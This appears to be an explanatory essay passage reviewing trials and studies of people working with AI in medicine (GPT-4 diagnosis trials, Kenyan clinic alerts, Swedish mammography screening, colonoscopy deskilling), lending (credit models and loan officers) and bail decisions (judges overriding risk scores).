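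If models learn to use the history well, radiologists will find it harder to add anything by reading a case alongside them. The two will share more information, and in the theory of Amin and colleagues, more overlap makes double-counting more harmful. People would then have to rely on facts that nobody has recorded, such as a patient's answer to a question that only the doctor thought to ask. The experiment could not measure the value of such facts because its radiologists never met the patients, whereas loan officers often meet their borrowers.

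## Do doctors decide better with a model's help?

Reading an X-ray is a narrow task. Most doctors also have to consider many possible illnesses and decide what to do next, and language models can advise on both. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of such advice, run in late 2023. Fifty American doctors, about half of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

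For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the whole answer. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone.

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a second trial, in which 92 doctors worked through up to five cases about treatment and further tests. The cases had no single right answer. For example, how to respond to a 2-centimetre lump found by chance in a lung depends on whether the patient is likely to come back for another appointment, how they feel about an invasive test and how long they can expect to live. Panels of experts decided in advance which answers were reasonable and assigned points to each.

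| Share of available points | Diagnosis trial (median) | Treatment trial (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

The 2-point gain in the diagnosis trial could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). In the treatment trial, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by an estimated 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), and doctors who used it spent about two minutes longer on each case.

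### Why GPT-4 alone beat doctors who could consult it

In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts and may never have seen answers that good, as Goh and colleagues suggest. The doctors may also have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The trial tested neither possibility, as Sánchez points out, so it doesn't show that doctors saw excellent answers and rejected them. Better prompts would help only if the problem was the quality of the answers doctors saw.

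The scoring also favoured thoroughness. Wrong entries lost no points, so a model that fills in every box has an advantage over a doctor who writes down only what seems important. GPT-4's score also comes from only three attempts at the six cases. Its estimated lead over doctors without it was 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30.

Neither trial found that doctors added anything measurable to GPT-4. In the treatment trial, doctors who used GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points either way. This result fits poorly with the view that models predict and people judge, because the cases were full of trade-offs and GPT-4 handled them about as well as the doctors it assisted. But the experts' points measured how many reasonable considerations an answer covered, not whether it correctly identified what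 a particular patient would want.

Clinicians had also written the cases and chosen which facts to include, so neither trial could show what doctors contribute by questioning and examining a patient. Both trials used a model from 2023. Newer models would probably score higher alone, but that doesn't mean doctors would make better use of them.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

When a tool runs automatically, its users don't need to write good prompts. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built such a tool, called AI Consult, into its electronic records. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship.

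The software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whenever a clinician finishes a field such as symptoms, tests, diagnosis or medicines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to read, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they don't have to follow it. Penda first tried running the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

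*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen in effect at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from a sample of visits. After a month for clinicians to get used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. The results imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

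OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Panel members who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreement more likely hid part of a real difference than created a false one.

At first, clinicians changed little in response to the alerts. The tool also ran invisibly for the comparison group, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. In one visit, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

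The alerts were informative but often wrong. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last alert about treatment was red, and in 34% where it was green. Some clinicians were therefore right to ignore a red alert.

### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

In this first study, the AI did not clearly improve patients' recovery. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

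*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that focused on patients' outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

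Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public (2026) described this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Some adjustment was necessary because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585. Still, this result is weak evidence of a benefit because the estimate changed direction after adjustment.

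The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

Six Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 2,000 visits, and they were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care did. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs correctly. Patients whose clinicians had the tool spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, and running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

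The family doctors who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The family doctors thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases, which leaves 716 unjustified responses. Even if those included all 195 cases of full acceptance, clinicians departed from the advice without good reason in 521 of the 805 cases where they didn't follow it fully.

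Some of those clinicians may have had reasons the experts didn't know about, such as a patient who had refused a test. But only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so few of the departures can have been clinicians catching the model's errors. The clinicians' clearest contribution was information, since the model's only input was what they had asked, observed and typed. Neither study measured the value of that information, because neither had a group in which the model decided alone.

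### One radiologist or two?

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) followed far more people for longer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious spots on images with scores of 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read the images before turning on the marks.

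| | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (women called back who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers (found after a clear screening, before the next one was due) | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a breast cancer screening trial, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI, with almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. The trial also measured interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include tumours that readers missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* summarises the final results, in which the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher.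 That range is too wide to show a reduction, but it rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling AI-supported screening no worse.

This is reassuring, given the experiments in which readers missed more cancers when a tool had failed to mark them. If that happened here, the AI's benefits seem to have made up for it.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the number of cancers found. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their patients had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could be harder, and some might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

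MASAI also tests a division of labour as much as it tests advice. The AI determined how many radiologists would read each image, and in most cases it effectively replaced the second reader. Hernström and colleagues also showed radiologists the risk score to set their expectations. They wanted to create what they call a "beneficial bias" that would make readers less likely to miss cancers in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. The trial can't separate the effects of the score, the marks and the allocation of readers.

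The radiologists' most visible contribution was to reject false alarms. The AI classed 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of them. Calling back the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did call back. Only 82 women in the whole AI group had an interval cancer, so most of the extra recalls would probably have been unnecessary. A stricter cut-off for the AI might also have avoided some of these recalls, but would perhaps have missed cancers.

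MASAI had no group in which the AI read alone, but ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did test this. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But Hernström and colleagues describe a Swedish study of 55,581 women, evidently the same one, in which two radiologists discussed the cases that the AI flagged. People may therefore contribute more by deciding which flagged cases need follow-up than by searching every image.

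### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Reviewers can catch a model's omissions only if they can still do the task without it. The first direct evidence that AI might weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which these marks raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Here too the doctor supplies the information, because the software can only mark what the camera shows.

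Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

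The study was observational, and Sánchez lists differences between patients, seasonal variation and wider trends as other possible explanations for the fall in detection. The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had the software, they assigned procedures to AI or no AI at random. Doctors therefore could not have lowered the detection rate in procedures without AI by using the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas. But random assignment does not make these patients comparable with those seen before the software arrived. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, though other differences may still have contributed. Centres that did not adopt AI during the same months would have made a useful comparison.

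Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that people who continually use AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would be a loss of effort more than ability, and it might be easier to reverse. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

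The results from the Kenyan clinics hint at the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. Clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool could flag them. They may also have learned to write notes that did not set off pop-ups, and they always knew a check was coming, so the drop does not show how they would have done without the tool. The results may differ from those for colonoscopy because AI Consult responds after clinicians have entered their own findings and decisions, whereas the colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is still looking for them.

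## When does a loan officer improve on a credit model?

Loan officers can often gather private information by questioning borrowers. Researchers can also check lending decisions against repayment, without needing a panel of experts like the one in the chest X-ray experiment.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compares human underwriters with an automated system, each working alone, in an experiment at one of America's largest car lenders. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application either to its underwriters, who decided whether to lend and on what terms, or to the automated system, which made the same decisions. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

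This comparison is more reliable than most because applicants were randomly assigned to the underwriters or the model. The two groups of applicants were similar, so researchers can compare the loans without knowing how refused applicants would have behaved. But the figures are profits per loan, so they don't count any extra business the underwriters may have won by charging interest rates about 0.4 percentage points lower.

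In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters did about as well as an automated system on simple, low-risk loans. They did worse on other loans, partly because of conflicts of interest. Lenders compete for each car buyer, and this lender placed restrictions on risky borrowers whose loan was more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who wanted to win the deal could offer a risky borrower a loan just below that limit. Borrowers who received such loans from human underwriters had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than those approved by the system, yet paid lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the system than for the underwriters.

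The gap was also larger where default was harder to predict, for example among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts. People in this experiment had the most trouble with these cases, although one might expect human discretion to be most useful there.

Models may lose their advantage when conditions change suddenly. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared American car loans just above and below credit scores at which lenders switch to more automation. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates near these cut-offs. After it began, the automated loans defaulted more often. Human underwriters seem to have responded to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. The pandemic resembled Meehl's broken leg, except that it affected millions of borrowers at once. This evidence is less direct than a randomised experiment, but it suggests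 that people can help in a crisis in ways that a comparison in normal times would miss. Lenders with both kinds of underwriting moved only a few more loans to human underwriters during the crisis, partly because those underwriters had little spare time.

### The file and the phone call

Lenders distinguish hard information, which they can record as numbers or categories, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of whether a borrower's explanation makes sense. In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) studied the two separately, using data on more than 30,000 small-business loans from a Chinese lender that had no credit model. Its officers read a file of hard information and could then phone the borrower. Interest rates were fixed, so the main decision was how much to lend.

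Liu trained a model to predict repayment from the file alone, then used it to give larger loans to borrowers who were more likely to repay. On loans kept out of the training data, this rule would have raised profits by at least 38%. The files contained 147 variables that were useful to the model, while individual officers used only 25 to 56. Officers also overreacted to striking bad news in a borrower's accounts, so they lent too little.

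To find out whether the phone calls helped, Liu trained a second set of models to imitate each officer's decisions, again from the file alone. When an officer lent more or less than the imitation predicted, the difference had to come from something outside the file, such as a phone call or a passing mood. These differences strongly predicted repayment, which they would not have done if they came only from moods. So although the officers used the file poorly, they were good at finding out things it left out. They also gathered more soft information after seeing the striking figures that misled them, perhaps because an unusual figure gave them a reason to call.

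These results support having a model assess the file and a person make the phone call. They do not show that an officer who has both the model's assessment and the information from the call will combine them well, which the radiologists struggled to do.

### Letting lenders adjust a score

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested what happens when people can add their own knowledge to a model's recommendation. The 428 lenders in their experiment were businesses that let customers pay later. All received credit scores and recommended credit limits from the company Credit2B, and many had internal rules that restricted how far they could depart from these. In late 2018, a randomly chosen half also got an on-screen slider to raise or lower a customer's limit based on their "expertise and private information".

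Over the next three months, payment behaviour and credit scores improved more among customers of lenders with the slider than among customers of the other lenders. All of the extra improvement came from private firms that had neither public accounts nor a presence on social media. The slider made no measurable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts. People improved on the model only where it had very little data, and such cases could become rarer as models gain access to more.

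Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but more future orders. The lenders may have accepted some late payments in return for sales, which the score did not reflect because Credit2B had trained its model only to predict late payment. Judged on credit risk alone, their decisions would look like bad judgment. Three months is too short to show whether the extra sales were worth the risk.

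Lenders can also benefit from seeing why a model made its recommendation. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people review loan applications with an algorithm's help, and varied how much information the reviewers had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the algorithm was already accurate, and that the gain came from a small set of cases in which people corrected its errors.

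Showing people the algorithm's reasons helped them disagree with it in the right cases, which reduces what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, though they did not disagree much more often. One useful warning sign was "self-contradiction", when the factors that the algorithm highlighted were inconsistent with each other. The overrides gave loans to good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused and did not significantly increase the number of bad loans. However, people who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

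Explanations may help only if people have enough information to check them. In a similar experiment at an Asian microloan company, *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) found that people did not improve on the model when given only extra information or only explanations. When given both, they significantly reduced the default rate. An evaluator can compare a named factor, such as income, with the rest of the application, which may be easier than judging whether a highlighted patch on an X-ray is relevant. This could explain why the heat maps described earlier helped clinicians so little. Giving people both information and explanations also narrowed gender gaps in lending, though a European Commission experiment described later tests more directly how people handle biased lending advice.

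### Profit under terms that nobody offered

The most detailed evidence from everyday lending comes from a company in Zhejiang, China. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI made every loan decision alone. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates prevented it from charging risky borrowers more, and partly because it wanted customers for whom soft information seemed more important.

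In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The lender's AI examines over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. On average, officers set higher credit limits, lower interest rates and longer terms than the AI recommended.

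The researchers estimate that officers earned the company 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. But officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. And since each borrower received only the officer's terms, the second figure depends on assumptions about what would have happened under the AI's. The paper gives this example of a borrower who received a credit limit of 200,000 yuan and used half of it:

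| | Officer's terms (actual) | AI's terms (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit, yuan | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Annual interest rate | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Amount borrowed, yuan | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Profit, yuan | 5,933 | 3,491 |
| Profit as a share of the amount borrowed | 5.9% | 7.0% |

The calculation assumes that a borrower with half the limit would borrow half as much and repay on the same schedule. The officer's contribution is 2.44% here, measured as the difference in profit divided by the amount actually borrowed. All of it comes from lending more, because each yuan lent on the AI's terms would earn more.

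The result can reverse under a different assumption about how much the borrower would have taken. This borrower wanted 100,000 yuan, which was within the AI's limit. If the borrower had taken that amount at the AI's rate, the profit would have been about 6,982 yuan and the officer's contribution about −1.05%. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic because borrowers with larger limits borrow more, even after accounting for their other characteristics. But officers may give larger limits to people they know want more money, so the pattern does not prove that raising a person's limit makes them borrow more.

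The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the study. For each of these, the researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to another borrower instead, at the previous month's average rate, and that this replacement borrower would have repaid just as the actual borrower did. If an officer approves someone the AI would have refused, and that person defaults, the replacement borrower is assumed to default too. The calculation therefore omits the benefit of the AI avoiding bad borrowers, even though avoiding them is one of the main purposes of a credit model.

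This problem is less serious here than at most lenders, because few of this company's borrowers ultimately fail to repay. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company may pressure borrowers through relatives or take them to court. Still, the average gain of about 1,000 yuan per loan is much less certain than a difference between two measured profits would be.

### Only the approved loans

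Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping information about refused applicants, so the study covers only approved loans. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the AI would accept. If that is right, the missing applicants are people the AI would also have refused. Chen and colleagues argue that leaving them out cannot affect the comparison, because the officer and the AI made the same decision.

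That argument works for the difference in profit, but it depends on the company's account of what its officers do. The missing data also make it impossible to tell how selective the officers were. Suppose the AI had recommended refusing 61 of 100 loans that officers approved. If officers upheld 600 other refusals, they overrode about 9% of the AI's refusals, probably after finding something special about those borrowers. If they upheld only 10, they overrode 86% and largely ignored the AI. The study can't distinguish these cases or show whether officers missed good borrowers whom the AI had also turned away, which is a form of the selective labels problem.

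### What made the officers better or worse

Comparisons between loans are more reliable than the overall average, because many errors in the estimated profits should affect different kinds of loan similarly. The researchers used officers' written comments to identify soft information. One officer wrote that a borrower's son might help with repayments, and another that a recent increase in debt had paid for a renovation. The table shows how much the officer's contribution differed from the contribution on other loans, converted into yuan per 100,000 borrowed. The average contribution across all loans was about 210 yuan.

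| | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Family might help to repay | 13% | +460 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Long comment by the officer | 25% | +370 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +220 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +220 |
| **Conflicts of interest and weak monitoring** | | |
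| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Officer behind on the number of approvals | 41% | −700 |
| Application handled in a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| **Possible distrust of the model** | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −480 |
| **Possible fatigue** | | |
| Decision close to a holiday | 5% | −380 |
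| Decision at a peak hour | 26% | −230 |

Long comments could go with high profits even if the soft information in them were useless. Officers have to justify their decisions in writing, so they may write more when they approve an unusually large loan, and under the study's main assumption a larger loan also tends to increase the estimated profit. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would take the same amount under the AI's limit, or as much of it as that limit allowed, only two of the five measures of soft information remained statistically significant, compared with all three measures of conflicts and weak monitoring. The study is therefore stronger evidence that personal ties and pressure to approve loans worsen decisions than that soft information improves them. Liu's results, which rely on actual repayment, provide some of the missing support for soft information.

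Some of the labels are also debatable. One officer told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model", so there was some distrust. But a borrower with several loans is mainly a complicated case, which officers may handle badly even if they trust the AI. That would fit the car-loan experiment, in which people did worse on complex loans. Busy hours are only a rough sign of fatigue, because officers may be hurried rather than tired.

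In July 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on defaults as well as the number of loans they approved. Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects increased profits more, and ties between officers and borrowers from the same province did less harm. But the signs of distrust and fatigue were associated with larger losses than before. Officers who have more to lose from a bad loan may work harder to learn about the borrower and become more reluctant to accept the AI's prediction. The company reorganised its loan department at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not explain all of these changes.

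### Can a model predict the adjustments too?

In *Managers Versus Machines*, Harding and Vasconcelos (2022) tested whether managers' overrides at a large American bank reflected intuition that no model could reproduce. A formula gave each business borrower a risk rating from 1 to 15, and a manager then reviewed the case and could change the rating. The data covered 37,449 ratings of 4,414 customers between 2010 and 2018.

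Managers often changed the formula's rating. Among loans that the formula rated 9 and whose final rating was within two steps of that, managers kept the rating for about 63%, moved 26% to a riskier rating and moved 11% to a safer one. Yet a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, matched the managers' final rating in almost 96% of cases, far more often than the formula did.

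The algorithm's inputs included answers to questions that seem to call for human insight, such as how a firm's managers had responded to a downturn. Someone at the bank had to judge this and record it as a grade. The result therefore shows that the new rating was mostly predictable once people had recorded what they knew, not that the bank could do without people who know its customers. Their judgments may have added little, though, because accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points when the researchers removed the graded answers and other descriptive data. The financial figures seem to have contained much of the same information.

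The bank's customers also appear in the data more than eight times each on average, so the algorithm may have learned from other ratings of the same firms. It might be less accurate for new customers.

Being able to predict a manager's adjustment also doesn't show that the adjustment was right. An algorithm trained on managers' ratings will reproduce their mistakes along with their insights. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test the ratings against outcomes, and their data contained only 359 defaults. The ratings that the algorithm got wrong could be careless, or they could reflect the exceptional cases ("broken legs") that justify having a manager. In Liu's data, the part of officers' decisions that a model could not predict contained useful information. The bank could use the algorithm for the predictable part and would then need managers mainly to supply new facts and notice exceptions.

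### Advice that customers will follow

A reviewer who changes nothing may still be useful if the review makes other people more willing to act on the result. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured this separately at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

The researchers trained a model that correctly predicted, for 73% of test loans, whether the borrower would default. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and gave their final advice on whether to invest. Their advice agreed with the AI's 70% of the time and was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The bankers' changes therefore didn't clearly make the advice better or worse, although a test this small could miss a modest drop in accuracy.

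Next, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest in ten loans, with a chance of receiving the real proceeds. They decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. One group was told that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. In each group, seven of the ten recommendations were right.

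Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without one, so differences in the advice may explain only part of the gap. The effect was concentrated in riskier loans.

Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice just as often, so an expectation that a banker and an AI would make a better team does not seem to explain why customers followed it. In an online experiment with 100 other people, the researchers gave everyone the same advice and the same accuracy figure. The results pointed to emotional trust, or how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

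A banker can make a separate contribution by persuading customers to accept advice without changing it. The value of this depends on how often the advice is right when the customer would otherwise have done something else. Suppose customers disagree with the advice in 100 decisions, and a banker persuades them to follow it in 15 more of these. If the advice is right in 70% of such cases, customers gain 10.5 right decisions and lose 4.5, for a net gain of 6. If it is right in only 30%, the net loss is 6.

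Following the advice was profitable in the experiment, and Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' final payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved. They warn, however, that the same trust could harm customers if the AI were unreliable. A banker who approved everything unread might inspire as much trust as one who checked carefully, because customers could see that a banker was involved but not what the banker did.

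Human advisers can be worse than AI models at protecting customers from fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed high-risk, fraudulent investments 13–14% of the time, while AI models almost never did. People also held back warnings more often than the models when an investor pressed them. The models were more cautious about sound investments too, endorsing 44% of the low-risk ones while people endorsed 78%, so investors who followed the models would have missed some good opportunities. But if customers trust a person more than an AI, and that person is more likely to approve a fraud, putting the person between the AI and the customer could increase the customer's losses, because the advice would be worse and the customer would be more likely to take it.

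## Are judges right when they overrule a risk score?

Bail judges see how defendants behave before trial only if they are released, just as loan officers see repayment only on the loans they approve. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, set bail, or order detention. A defendant who can't pay the bail stays in jail.

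Many American courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that most of the tools that produce these scores use simple statistics rather than machine learning. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), adds up points for criminal history, the current charge and age, and leaves out race and gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime.

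A second step turns the scores into a recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this step reflects each area's policies, values, laws and resources. The same scores can therefore lead to "release" in one county and "cash bail" in another.

The predictions are fairly weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. When one defendant later misbehaved and another did not, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64% and 73% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the chest X-ray model described earlier achieved 85%. A judge with useful extra information should have a good chance of predicting better than these tools.

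### Judges and a score at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges outperform a risk score, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for defendants with the highest risk score for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

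Judges sometimes override a score only because they want to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) there would have been if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released instead. A judge who agrees with the score's ranking of defendants but prefers a different cut-off would have the same result as the score, so any difference comes from disagreeing about who is risky.

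This comparison requires an estimate of how detained low-scoring defendants would have behaved if released. The court's shift system in effect assigned cases to judges at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and others released fewer. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the share released. They then fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released. The estimate was 13.8% for defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

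About 90% of the judges did worse than the score. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the score, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. About 10% did better than the score. Luck does not explain the differences between judges, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half.

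The 90% figure holds up well. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and allowed for a range of outcomes beyond it, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score. The comparison with chance is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. It also implies, oddly, that judges detained people who were less likely to misbehave than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved, the rate among detained defendants would be only about 9%. That is possible, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would change the 9% by about six points.

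### What the better judges did differently

The researchers compared judges who had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the risk score with all other judges. The second group is called "high-skill", though it would include a judge with an 80% probability of being worse. The contrasts below are therefore between clearly weak judges and the rest, not between the top 10% and the others.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and used its inputs, such as criminal history, in almost the same way. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those inputs alone, much as Liu did with loan officers. The two models performed about equally well, but the better judges outperformed their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed in how they used private information.

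Most of this information was in a written report, which showed the scores along with details of the charge, the defendant's address and notes from a pretrial officer. Judges in this city generally used the report to decide before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Weaker judges were more likely than better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning in the officer's notes, both of which do predict misconduct. A model could use the same report, so the better judges' advantage, like the radiologists', may not last.

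Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand cash bail, while better judges were 13 points more likely to require supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug and alcohol conditions. If such requirements reduce misconduct, some of the better judges may have helped defendants avoid misconduct without being any better than their colleagues at predicting it.

Weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After a judge handled the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The rate fell by 5.6 points among weaker judges and did not fall among better ones.

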